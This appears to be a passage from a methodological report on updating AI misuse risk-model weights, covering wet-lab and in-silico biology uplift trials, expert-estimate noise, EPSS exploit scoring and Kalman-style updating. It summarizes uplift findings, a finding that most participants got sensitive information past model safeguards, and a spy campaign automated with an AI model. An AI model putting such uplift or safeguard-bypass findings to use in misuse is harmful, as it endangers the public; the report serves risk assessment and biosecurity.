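A part of an attack that changes slowly can still have an unstable weight. In the DNA screening example, the weight of laboratory skill fell from 0.57 to 0.36 and then rose to 0.52, although attackers' skill stayed the same. The weight changed because design skill became more useful and then less so. The main objection to these two premises, that some parts of an attack change slowly, such as hands-on laboratory skill and the organization an attack needs, therefore does not refute them.

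A slow part of a pathway limits the total harm that pathway can cause. If almost nobody could do the laboratory work, better or worse DNA screening would only redistribute a very small risk, and a score that combined biology with hacking would barely change. It therefore matters whether AI is making laboratory work easier.

### What laboratory trials found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this question. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how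 much AI helps when these filters are absent.

Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Such a small difference could easily be chance. But participants with AI got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. From the pooled results, the team estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

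AI helped much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on such tasks as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest problems, and those with AI beat experts without it on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that people could get more help from the same models as they learn to use them. If so, the true weights could drift even without a new model.

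For a rough estimate from these figures, suppose a pathway has one computer-based step and one laboratory step, and AI multiplies the chance of success by 4.16 at the computer and 1.42 in the laboratory. Accuracy on test questions is only a stand-in for success at a real step. The logarithmic formula gives the laboratory step 20% of the uplift. The two ends of the laboratory interval give shares of −17% and 40%, so the best available trial leaves the laboratory share very uncertain, even for the summer when it took place.

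People disagree about why AI helped so little. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video can show a technique.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found another explanation in the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer, before starting the hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 participants with AI as having requested the right materials, but only 29 used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 completed the task. The success rate for the hands-on part, which had looked like the main obstacle, could therefore be as high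 as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

The AI models had often given wrong advice about the choice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 participants who started the task had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate may be too high, because the people who chose correctly could also have been better at laboratory work.

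*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. A novice can learn routine manual techniques in days or weeks, but learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. Jia and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, think people rely too much on inexperience as a protection, because the simplest kinds of misuse need mainly the routine skills. The trial partly supports this view, since more than half of the participants without AI succeeded at growing cells, which the trial's researchers had expected to be hard for novices.

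Automation may further reduce the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its supplies and deal with some equipment failures. The demonstrations do not show that a novice could do dangerous work there.

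There is less evidence that AI is changing the organization an attack needs. Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and did not ask them to combine the tasks into one project. Murray and colleagues report that attempts per attacker never contributed most to uplift in SaferAI's cyber study. The simulated experts attributed this to attackers' lack of infrastructure and the greater risk that the police would detect them.

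Analysts could therefore reasonably update their estimates of attackers' money, equipment and accomplices less often than their estimates of access to AI. They should update their estimates of laboratory success more often than those of money, equipment and accomplices, because part of what looked like a lack of skill in 2025 was the result of bad advice from AI.

### How much drift experts could detect

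When analysts cannot measure a change directly, they can ask experts to estimate the risk again. The SaferAI study shows how difficult this is. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each quantity, the nine gave a best guess and the lowest and highest values they found plausible.

For each of nine experts, Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group's average. Experts who take disagreement as a sign that they may be wrong should give wider ranges when they are further from the average. The correlations ran from 0.08, almost no relationship, to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts seem to have been consistently too confident or not confident enough. Even a correlation of 1 would not show that an expert was right, because the whole group could be wrong.

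Some estimates were also strange. One expert gave an estimate one third of the no-AI baseline, perhaps without having looked at that baseline. Another gave the same estimate no matter how hard a task the AI could solve.

The simulated experts' probabilities were never more than 15% away from the human experts', but their estimates of quantities differed by up to 70%. These differences compound when the model multiplies its factors. The human experts' estimate of AI's total effect on risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'.

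Suppose each estimate of the harm on a pathway is typically wrong by a factor of k, and the errors are independent. The weights depend on the ratio of harm on one pathway to harm on another. Measuring a change in that ratio takes four estimates, two at each date, so the measured change is typically wrong by a factor of k². Such estimates could therefore detect drift only if the ratio changed by a factor of at least k⁴, which is about two standard errors on a logarithmic scale.

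| Typical error in each estimate | Smallest change in the ratio that would stand out |
|---|---|
| 15% | 1.7-fold |
| Twofold | 16-fold |
| 3.3-fold (an estimate that is 70% too low) | About 120-fold |
| Tenfold | 10,000-fold |

The differences between human and simulated experts suggest what sizes of error are plausible, though they don't measure error directly because nobody knows the true values. The patch in the two-route example changed the ratio fivefold, which experts could detect only if their typical error were less than about 50%.

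Asking the same experts the same questions each time would help, because the errors they repeated would cancel. If the errors at the two dates had a correlation of 0.9, experts who were typically wrong by a factor of 3.3 could detect a 4.6-fold change. They would notice the patch but could still miss the twofold change that would reverse the ranking of the two systems.

A switch from human to simulated experts could look much like the effect of the patch. Suppose human experts estimated both routes before the patch, and simulated experts then re-estimated only the exploit route and underestimated the number of attempts by 70%. Exploits would seem to cause three successful attacks a year instead of 10, and the weight of phishing would appear to rise from 0.167 to 0.31, about three-quarters of the rise that the patch caused.

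The laboratory trial was a rare chance to compare experts' predictions with a measured result. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before they knew the outcome. The median forecast was that 27% of participants with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 40% and 30%.

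The median forecasts imply that AI would multiply laboratory success by 2.25. In the two-step illustration, the laboratory step would then account for 36% of the uplift, compared with 20% using the trial's pooled estimate. This 16-percentage-point fall would be a correction rather than drift, because the forecasts and the trial concern the same summer.

### What trials and records can detect

Repeating the trial would be a more direct way to look for drift, but low success rates make trials imprecise. After learning the results, the forecasters expected 11% of participants with AI to succeed in 2030. A new trial of the same size would have about a one-in-four chance of distinguishing that from the 5.2% who succeeded in 2025. Each group would need about 400 people, more than five times as many as in 2025, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

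A large jump would be easier to detect. METR (2026), a nonprofit AI evaluator that worked on the trial with Active Site, gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would inform policy. A trial of the original size would detect an uplift of that size about three times in four.

Existing studies are too different from one another to show a trend. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares past trials of how much AI helps people with biological and other weapons. Two of the laboratory studies in its table had only 8 and 10 participants. In a trial reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), novices wrote plans but did no laboratory work, and the results were not statistically significant. The trial also compared a new model, Beam, with an existing one, Kimi K3. This is a sensible way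 to measure how much releasing Beam would add to the risk, but analysts can't combine the result with earlier measurements of how much AI helps compared with the internet alone.

Records of defenses can be much more precise. Suppose a company's records show that defenses on the exploit route used to fail 50% of the time and now fail 10% of the time, and each figure is typically off by a tenth of its value. If an analyst changes only this number in the model, the errors in the other numbers are the same at both dates and cancel, so even a 1.3-fold change would be detectable. The analyst would still miss the attackers who switched to phishing, unless someone also counted attempts.

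The fourth premise therefore holds for defenses that someone measures directly, such as patch installation or the accuracy of a DNA screen. It mostly fails for quantities that only experts can estimate, such as the number of attackers, unless the change is very large.

### What re-estimation costs

According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of full-time work. METR adds that testing several models in one trial costs little more than testing one, because most of the costs are fixed. AI companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Expert estimates are also slow, taking weeks or months according to Murray and colleagues.

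These costs are small compared with the harm at stake. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered both surveys, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once they knew the trial's results. For an outbreak costing $1 trillion, a difference of 0.1 percentage points equals $1 billion in expected damage. But a better estimate prevents harm only if it changes somebody's decision, and 30 of the 65 forecasters did not change their estimate.

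Re-estimation also introduces new errors. Suppose an old and a new estimate of a weight are each typically off by 0.10, independently of each other. Analysts can keep the old estimate, replace it with the new one, or average the two.

| True drift in the weight | Typical error if they keep the old estimate | If they replace it | If they average the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
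| 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The fourth premise fails when the drift is smaller than the standard error of the estimated change, here 0.14, because averaging the old and new estimates is then more accurate than replacing the old one. When analysts cannot measure drift well, they should therefore move the weights only part of the way toward the new estimate.

Another drawback is that old and new scores are no longer comparable. After the patch, the score of the system that is good at phishing rises from 0.47 to 0.60, though the system has not changed. A reader who did not know about the new weights could mistake the rise for AI progress.

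Frequent re-estimation also gives whoever sets the weights more chances to choose convenient ones. Suppose a system's true score is one standard error above a threshold that would require stronger safeguards. A single re-estimate has a 16% chance of falling below the threshold. If the developer commissions four independent re-estimates and publishes the lowest, the chance rises to 50%, even if none of the results are falsified.

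Hong and colleagues relaxed a criterion for success after their trial had ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the change to favor a result. People who set weights could likewise commit to a method before they know which systems it will favor.

The fifth premise is therefore stronger for updating a few measured defenses than for a complete re-estimation, which is slow, noisy and open to manipulation. Collecting records on those few defenses costs much less and involves fewer judgment calls.

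### The circularity objection

Updating weights for defenses can also encourage the circular argument that a filter can be removed because it works. In the earlier filter example, exploit-finding has a weight of 0.10 while the filter works perfectly and 0.33 without it.

Suppose the company's testers are short of time and stop testing abilities with low weights. The next model would let attackers find a usable exploit in 80% of attempts instead of 40%, but nobody measures this. Customers complain about the filter, and a manager points out that exploit-finding barely counts in the risk score. The company removes the filter, and the expected number of successful attacks rises from 6.3 a year to 25.

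Keeping the weights fixed at their values from before the filter would have prevented this. More frequent updates would have lowered the weight sooner, so the objection applies directly to continual re-estimation.

The usual reply is to keep both weights and use the undefended one, here 0.33, when making decisions about the filter. Murray and colleagues propose an access probability that would serve the same purpose, because it keeps the danger of the ability and the strength of the safeguard as separate numbers.

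This reply works only if testing without the safeguard continues. Otherwise the undefended weight also goes out of date. In the example, it should have risen to 0.40 with the new model. Using models without classifiers, as Active Site did, is the right way to estimate an undefended weight. Testing with safeguards in place measures something different, and sometimes shows that the safeguards do little. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

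Two weights may also be too few when safeguards back each other up. Suppose an account check and a filter each independently stop 99% of malicious attempts. Removing either one would let only 1% of attempts through, so each looks dispensable, but if two teams each removed one and relied on the other, every attempt would get through. Five safeguards have 32 possible combinations, too many for a company to publish a set of weights for each, but it could at least publish one set that assumes all of its own safeguards are absent.

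The choice between the two weights also depends on whether a decision can be reversed. METR proposes a laboratory trial about every six months, with cheaper tests in between, but only for releases that a developer can partly undo, for example by tightening the filter on a model it hosts. A developer that publishes a model's files can't do this, so the decision to publish should rest on weights that assume the developer's safeguards are gone.

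Keeping both weights answers the objection on these conditions, but it lets a company choose between two numbers. The company should state which weight it will use for each decision before it calculates either.

### Alternatives to continual re-estimation

The table compares the alternatives using the two AI systems from the patching example. Each row gives the score the system would get after the patch.

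| Approach | System good at exploits | System good at phishing | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights from before the patch | 0.58 | 0.47 | The system good at exploits is more dangerous |
| Use each system's worst case | 0.58 | 0.70 | The system good at phishing is more dangerous |
| Use a range of weights | 0.35–0.58 | 0.47–0.70 | The ranking is uncertain |
| Keep the structure and update the patching figure | 0.45 | 0.60 | The system good at phishing is more dangerous |

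(The worst cases and ranges run from the weights before the patch to those that would apply if every attacker switched to phishing.)

Fixed weights take little work to maintain, make scores comparable across years and can't be manipulated later. They suit measuring AI progress, because a score can change only if the system does. But after the patch, they rank the wrong system as more dangerous.

A worst-case score assumes the defenses that make each system look most dangerous. This protects against underestimating a system, and a new safeguard cannot lower the score as long as the worst case leaves that safeguard out. But the two scores are a poor basis for ranking, because one assumes that the company never sped up its patching and the other assumes that every attacker uses phishing. Evidence for worst cases is also hard to get. Hong and colleagues warn that their trial may not suitably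 estimate the worst that the leading models could do, because novices are still learning to use AI and other people may build better tools around it.

With a range of weights, analysts accept a conclusion only if it holds for every set of weights in the range. In the example, they could conclude that both systems score above 0.3 but not which is more dangerous. This method suits expert estimates that differ by a factor of ten. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe other researchers' related proposal to sort risks into bands that each span orders of magnitude. A tenfold disagreement might then move a risk by only a band or so. However, a wide range of weights can leave important questions unanswered, and whoever sets its limits can widen it to avoid an unwelcome conclusion.

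The fourth approach keeps the model's pathways and expert estimates but updates the measurable numbers. The SaferAI method already does this for AI progress, since analysts can enter new test results without asking the experts again. They could enter measurements of defenses in the same way. In the example, this approach ranks the two systems correctly but understates the gap between them because it doesn't account for the attackers who switched.

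But a fixed structure cannot include a pathway that nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach. The experts' estimates can also become outdated, because the same test result could mean a different level of risk if criminals started using AI in a new way.

### The conclusion that survives

The five premises do not justify re-estimating every weight continually. Defenses change unevenly, and by enough to reverse comparisons between AI systems. But analysts can measure only some of the changes well, and expert estimates are often too noisy to show whether the rest have happened.

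The argument supports continually updating only the data on defenses that change quickly, differ between pathways and leave reliable records, such as patch installation, the coverage of DNA screening and the availability of unfiltered AI models. Analysts should change the model's structure and the experts' estimates only when specific evidence contradicts them, such as a new pathway or a trial with a clearly different result. For quantities that nobody can measure well, they should use a range.

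The case for continually testing models with their safeguards off is stronger than the case for continually re-estimating weights. This is true even for abilities whose weight is now close to zero, because a developer may remove a filter or someone may publish an equally capable model without one.

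## How to re-estimate weights and keep scores comparable

Two fields already update their risk estimates as conditions change. Security teams use daily predictions of which software flaws attackers will exploit, and nuclear plants revise their safety models when they change their equipment. An update to the software predictions can also make old and new scores hard to compare.

### Daily predictions of exploitation

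The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each published software flaw a probability that attackers will exploit it within the next 30 days. The company Empirical Security calculates the scores, and the association FIRST publishes them. Mertens (2026) writes in *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* that the model takes about 1,400 signals from sources such as exploit databases and threat reports and updates them daily.

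An older system, CVSS, rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The base score depends on things like how complicated an attack would be and how much damage it could do, which rarely change after publication. CVSS base scores therefore resemble fixed weights, while EPSS scores resemble weights that are re-estimated every day.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared EPSS and CVSS for a team that has time to examine only 5% of new flaws. They ranked 38,368 flaws from 2025 by their scores 30 days after publication, then checked which ones entered the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws in the following 180 days. Of the 40 that did, 16 were in the top 5% by EPSS and five were in the top 5% by CVSS. A random 5% would contain two on average.

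The CVSS result depends partly on luck, because thousands of flaws share a score of 9.8 and a tie-breaking rule determined most of the list. Even the best choice among them would have found only nine. For flaws from the first quarter of 2026, EPSS found three of 11 and CVSS found four, but a different tie-breaking rule could have put EPSS ahead. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that later entered the catalogue were on neither list.

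This is some evidence that updating helps, but EPSS might have done better in 2025 just because it predicts exploitation and CVSS doesn't. A better test would compare current EPSS scores with EPSS scores frozen months earlier. Anyone could run this test, since FIRST keeps an archive of the daily scores.

Martinuz and Ceravolo also measured how much the rankings changed between the seventh and the thirtieth day after publication. In the 2025 data, 13.5% of the EPSS list of top priorities was new by day 30, compared with 24.6% of the CVSS list. Yet the EPSS ranking as a whole moved more: one flaw in ten shifted by at least 7.6% of the ranking's length under EPSS, compared with 3.6% under CVSS. In early 2026, the figures were 18.7% and 5.1%. A list of top priorities can therefore stay fairly stable while the underlying scores change a lot.

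One flaw from December 2025 shows both kinds of movement. Its EPSS score rose from 0.035 on day 7 to 0.638 on day 30. Its CVSS score, though nominally fixed, fell from 9.9 to 8.8 because the researchers' rules replaced another organization's rating with one from the US National Vulnerability Database once that existed. The flaw dropped off the CVSS list, and in March 2026 it entered the catalogue of exploited flaws.

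Daily updates can still arrive too late. *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, a small study by Nucleus Security, which sells vulnerability management, found that most of the movement in EPSS scores came within 72 hours after a flaw entered the catalogue. By then the score mostly confirmed what defenders already knew. Capability weights would have the same weakness if analysts updated them only after a well-publicized attack.

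### What happens when the scoring model changes

EPSS scores also change when the developers replace the model, which they have done four times since the public launch in 2021. *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (2024), which covers the replacements of February 2022 and March 2023, found that individual scores changed abruptly but usually only slightly. It also found that small changes in the scores of a few flaws could still cause a large change in a measure that combines many flaws of the same type.

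If each of 500 flaws has an estimated 0.1% chance of exploitation, and the chances are independent, the chance that attackers will exploit at least one is 39%. If a new estimation method raises each estimate to 0.2%, the combined chance becomes 63%. Capability weights also combine many small probabilities, so a modest change of method could change them a lot.

The latest replacement, EPSS version 5, came out on June 15, 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a test of how well versions 4 and 5 rank exploited flaws above the rest. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1. Version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633. The company has an interest in a good result, but it ran both models on the same data, as a fair comparison requires.

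Scores for different versions are comparable only if they come from tests on the same data. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which introduced version 3, reports that version 3 scored 0.779 on a similar measure, up from 0.429 for version 2. Version 4's score of 0.514 comes from a test on different data, so the drop from 0.779 does not show that the predictions became much worse.

A change of model can look just like a change in danger. According to cvelogic's *CVE-2025-15607*, the score of one flaw rose from 0.31% to 1.95% on the day version 5 came out, after weeks of much smaller moves. The makers had recalibrated the model's probabilities for version 5, so the sixfold rise probably reflects the new model. By contrast, cvelogic's *CVE-2025-47608* shows another flaw jumping from 0.03% to 36.41% in October 2025, when the makers had not replaced the model. Something about that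 flaw, or about what people knew of it, had presumably changed. (These are two individual histories, and they do not show how version 5 affected scores in general.)

Severity scores can also shift when the scoring method changes. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) compares ratings of 113 flaws under two versions of CVSS. Their average base score was 6.37 under version 2 and 7.55 under version 3.

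Such jumps matter most to people who act on cutoffs. Mertens published a script that labels a flaw "medium" if its EPSS score is at least 10%, "high" at 50% and "critical" at 90%. A recalibration that raised a flaw's score from 8% to 12% would change its label even if attackers had done nothing new. Users may also not notice that the model has changed. Mertens's April 2026 post describes version 3 as current, more than a year after version 4 replaced it.

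A publisher that changes how it calculates scores should at least announce the change. When the security company Trend Micro (2026) changed its calculation of customers' risk scores in June, it told them that any resulting shift reflected better data and not a change in their security. That warning helps, but a customer whose score rose by five points still can't tell whether part of the rise came from a change in their security. To find out, the customer needs both the old and the new score for the same day. Empirical Security's *EPSS Models* describes a service that makes this comparison possible by offering older versions of EPSS alongside the newest.

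### Living safety assessments

Nuclear operators model how combinations of equipment failures and human errors could damage a reactor's core. In a "living" probabilistic safety assessment, analysts keep that model up to date with the plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency described the practice in a 1999 technical document, IAEA-TECDOC-1106.

When a plant adds a pump, changes a procedure or collects new failure data, analysts check whether this affects the plant's risk model. They revise the model soon after a large change and save small changes for a regular update. They document each part of the model so that others can trace it to the plant's records or to a stated assumption. Many plants connect the model to a risk monitor, a program that recalculates the risk when workers take equipment out of service for repairs.

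Keeping a model's structure and updating only its measurable numbers is much like using a risk monitor. An operator who takes a pump out of service changes one input in the monitor and leaves the expert judgments alone. Someone maintaining capability weights could likewise enter a new patching rate, or mark a misuse filter as absent, without asking experts to repeat their judgments.

### Why these fields have better data

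*Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence that attackers exploit about 12,000 different flaws every month. EPSS's developers can therefore check a prediction after 30 days and correct the model if the prediction was wrong. Accidents that damage a nuclear reactor's core are rare, but pumps and valves fail often enough across the world's reactors for engineers to estimate their failure rates. The engineers also know how the plant is built, and installing a second pump doesn't change how the first one behaves.

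Jackson and colleagues point out that insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, while the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. They add that traditional safety assessments assume analysts can identify most ways of failing in advance, which does not hold for AI systems that can do many things in many settings. The best substitute is to look for parts of a pathway that produce frequent data, as pumps and valves do. Patch installation and DNA screening tests are examples, but attackers' intentions do not produce data of this kind.

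A large dataset may measure something narrower than people think. In a critique of EPSS version 2, the security center CERT/CC (2022) explained that a flaw counted as "exploited" when a sensor in certain companies' networks detected an attempt. The attempt didn't have to succeed, which helps to explain how 12,000 flaws a month could count as exploited when official catalogues list far fewer. Only about 10% of flaws had a sensor rule that could detect them. CERT/CC guessed that the sensors were mostly in ordinary offices, and noted that EPSS gave low scores to flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in internet-connected devices.

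Later versions of EPSS use more sources of data, but NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) still says that it "has known inaccurate values" and proposes an additional measure for the chance that someone has already exploited a flaw. Weights that analysts re-estimate from incident reports would have similar gaps. For example, if nobody monitors hospital equipment, attacks on it will seem rare no matter how often analysts update the weights.

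SaferAI's formula for dividing up AI uplift compares each factor's value with AI to its value without AI, so it needs data on attacks without AI. Jackson and colleagues expect this data to become harder to find as attackers adopt AI in ways that investigators cannot see. By 2028, for example, incident records might describe the values with AI well but contain little about the values without it. Analysts would then have to keep using an old baseline or run trials in which some people work without AI.

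### When to update

In their September 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues consider two remedies for static risk models. Modelers could build changes in attack and defense into the model, for example by adding a part that predicts how defenders will respond. But every addition requires estimating more numbers, most of which would be uncertain. Or they could keep the model simple and update it often.

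The participants did not agree on how often to re-estimate the weights. They generally thought that modelers should update them when new evidence appears, not only on a fixed schedule. With a schedule alone, modelers would update too rarely when things change quickly and waste effort when they don't. For instance, the assumption that only selected organizations could use a Mythos-class AI system failed in June 2026, but modelers who reviewed the weights only each April would have kept it for another ten months.

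The paper gives four events that could trigger an update. The examples and the last column apply them to cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Trigger | Example | What to re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The release of a much more capable model | Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks | Attackers' chance of getting unfiltered help with hacking |
| A new kind of attack campaign | Spies used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in a campaign | The weight of carrying out many steps in sequence |
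| The result of a new capability evaluation | Active Site's trial found less help with laboratory work than forecasters had expected | The effect of AI on laboratory success |
| The failure of a core assumption | The ransomware group Cl0p moved toward stealing data without encrypting it | The weight of encrypting a victim's files |

Each trigger needs a precise definition, because a developer that decides for itself whether a new model is "significantly more capable" can put off an unwelcome update. Where records exist, a numerical threshold would work better. In the two-route example, defenses on the exploit route originally failed 50% of the time. A 1.3-fold change is detectable with good records, so the company could agree to recalculate the weights whenever the measured rate falls below 38% or rises above 65%.

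Triggers also tend to pick up dramatic events, such as a major attack, and miss gradual changes, such as companies patching slightly faster. If a defense's failure rate fell by 2% a month, no single month would stand out, but the rate would be 38% lower after two years. An occasional scheduled review would catch this, which is a reason to use scheduled reviews as well as triggers, as nuclear plants do.

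Some participants worried that nobody would have the resources for this work. According to the paper, risk modeling and AI evaluation are under-resourced and will struggle to keep up with new risks. Volunteers and donated data can sustain a project for a while, but CERT/CC warned in 2022 that EPSS could disappear if a few key people stopped contributing or began charging for their data.

Jackson and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis, in which a modeler varies one input and sees how much the result changes. This can save effort by showing which inputs affect the weights. In the two-route example, an error in the probability of network movement changes none of the weights, but the number of attackers who switch routes after a patch does change them. Phishing has a weight of 0.357 if nobody switches and 0.5 if everyone does. A team with time to investigate only one of these inputs should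 investigate switching.

### How far to trust a new estimate

Analysts should move a weight further toward a new estimate when the true weight changes quickly compared with the typical error in each estimate.

Suppose the natural logarithm of a weight drifts at random, with a variance of 0.01 a month. The logarithm's typical monthly change is the square root of that, 0.1, which changes the weight by about 10%. Analysts re-estimate the weight every month, and the error in the estimated logarithm has a variance of 0.09, so each estimate of the weight is typically wrong by about 35%.

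Write q for the variance of the drift, r for the variance of the error, and V for the analysts' remaining uncertainty just before a new estimate arrives. The best share of the distance to move, K, is:

K = V / (V + r)

If the analysts are very uncertain about the old value, V is large and they should move most of the way. If the new estimate is very noisy, r is large and they should hardly move. After the update, their uncertainty falls to K × r, and a month of drift then adds q. Over time the two effects balance, so that V = Kr + q. Solving the two equations gives:

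V = (q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2 = (0.01 + √0.0037) / 2 ≈ 0.035

K = 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.09) ≈ 0.28

The analysts should therefore move about 28% of the way toward each new estimate. Engineers call this method a Kalman filter and use it to track things like the position of an aircraft from imprecise radar readings. If the current weight is 0.20 and the new estimate is 0.30, the updated weight is about 0.22. (The analysts work with logarithms, and afterward they rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.)

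With this rule, the weight is typically wrong by about 17% after an update, half the error from adopting each new estimate in full. Never updating would give a smaller error than either method for the first month or two after a good estimate, but the weight would typically be off by more than 40% after a year.

The right share varies a great deal with the quality of the estimates.

| Typical error in each monthly estimate | Share of the distance to move | Months until the weight reflects 90% of a lasting change |
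|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 3 |
| 35% | 28% | 7 |
| 3.3-fold | 8% | 28 |

A measured patching rate might belong in the first row, and some expert estimates of the number of attackers belong in the last. Analysts using those expert estimates would need more than two years to take in most of a change, and by then the defenses would probably have changed again, so re-estimating such a quantity every month achieves little.

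When estimates are less frequent, each new one should get more weight, because the old value has had longer to go out of date. If the analysts in the main example produced an estimate of the same quality once a year, they should move 67% of the way from the old value to the new estimate. Their typical error would be 28% just after an update and 53% just before the next one. The monthly schedule keeps the error between 17% and 21% but takes twelve times as much work, unless the analysts only need to read off records that somebody already collects.

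The calculation assumes that weights drift gradually, so analysts make only small adjustments in ordinary months. A sudden change, such as the publication of an unfiltered model, calls for a larger adjustment. If a trigger event leads analysts to think a weight may have changed by about a factor of two in either direction, their uncertainty before the next estimate is much greater, and the same formula moves the weight about 85% of the way toward that estimate.

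It also assumes that errors are independent from month to month. If the same experts underestimate the number of attackers every time, averaging their answers will not remove the error, and analysts will be too confident in the result. Several risk models with different assumptions can expose some of these shared mistakes. Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping more than one model, and suggest that agreement on a ranking can be useful even when the models disagree about the size of the damage.

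Analysts rarely know q and r in advance, but a long series of estimates contains evidence about both, because real changes tend to last and errors tend to disappear in the next estimate. In the main example, about 47% of any monthly jump would reverse the following month on average. If jumps hardly ever reversed, analysts could trust the estimates much more. Analysts could try to estimate q and r this way from EPSS, which has years of daily scores. Capability weights have no such history yet, so publishers will have to guess the first values of q and r and should state them.

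### Fixed, current and chained weights

Even with perfect updates, scores from different years would still be hard to compare. Economists face the same problem when they measure inflation. Suppose a family buys 10 coffees and two teas a week at $2 each. Coffee then rises to $3, and the family switches to two coffees and 10 teas. The original basket has risen 42%, from $24 to $34. The new basket would have cost $24 at the old prices and now costs $26, a rise of 8%.

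Both figures are correct. A Laspeyres index keeps the original basket, so it exaggerates inflation for a family that has stopped buying much coffee. A Paasche index uses the current basket, so it doesn't show how much the family's old habits would now cost. A chained index updates the basket regularly, measures the change in prices over each short period and links the results.

A capability score works like a consumer price index, with test results in place of prices and risk weights in place of the basket. Attackers who switch to phishing after defenders patch another route are like a family that switches from coffee to tea when coffee becomes more expensive.

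The two-route example began with weights of 0.333 for exploit-finding, 0.5 for network movement and 0.167 for phishing. After the patch, 60 of the 100 exploit attempts switched to phishing, and the weights became 0.045, 0.5 and 0.455. Suppose a developer replaces model A with model B. Model A completes 90% of the exploit-finding tasks, 50% of the network-movement tasks and 30% of the phishing tasks. Model B completes 40%, 50% and 80%.

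| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.600 | 0.427 |
| Model B | 0.517 | 0.632 |

The successor, model B, looks less dangerous than model A by 0.083 with the old weights, but more dangerous by 0.205 with the new ones. The developer published 0.600 for model A before the patch and will publish 0.632 for model B after it. A reader who compares these two scores sees a rise of 0.032 and may conclude that the developer's models have barely changed.

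Cutoffs make the confusion worse. Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 0.55. Under the old weights the promise covers model A but not model B, and under the new weights it covers B but not A. A developer that sets such a cutoff should state in advance which weights apply and what happens to the cutoff when the weights change.

### Splitting a change in a score

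The rise of 0.032 combines a change in the models with a change in the weights. The Shapley method separates them by averaging over the two possible orders:

change from capability = (−0.083 + 0.205) / 2 ≈ +0.061

change from weights = (−0.173 + 0.115) / 2 ≈ −0.029

The second line uses the change in each model's score when the weights change. Model A's score falls from 0.600 to 0.427, and model B's score rises from 0.517 to 0.632. The two parts add up to the published rise.

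A reader can also split each ability's contribution to the score change into two parts. The part due to capability is the change in the test result times the average of the old and new weights. The part due to weights is the change in the weight times the average of the two models' test results.

| Ability | Change from capability | Change from weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit-finding | −0.095 | −0.187 |
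| Network movement | 0 | 0 |
| Phishing | +0.155 | +0.158 |
| Total | +0.061 | −0.029 |

(The figures may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

This table is more informative than the totals, which show only that the score rose by 0.032. The developer's new model got much worse at finding exploits and much better at phishing, just as phishing became the more important route.

The average of +0.061 combines a fall and a larger rise, so whether model B is more dangerous depends on the defenses. Because B lost as much on exploit-finding as it gained on phishing, it scores higher whenever phishing has more weight than exploit-finding. A publisher should report the weights at which the ranking changes as well as the average, so that readers who distrust the published weights can reach their own conclusion.

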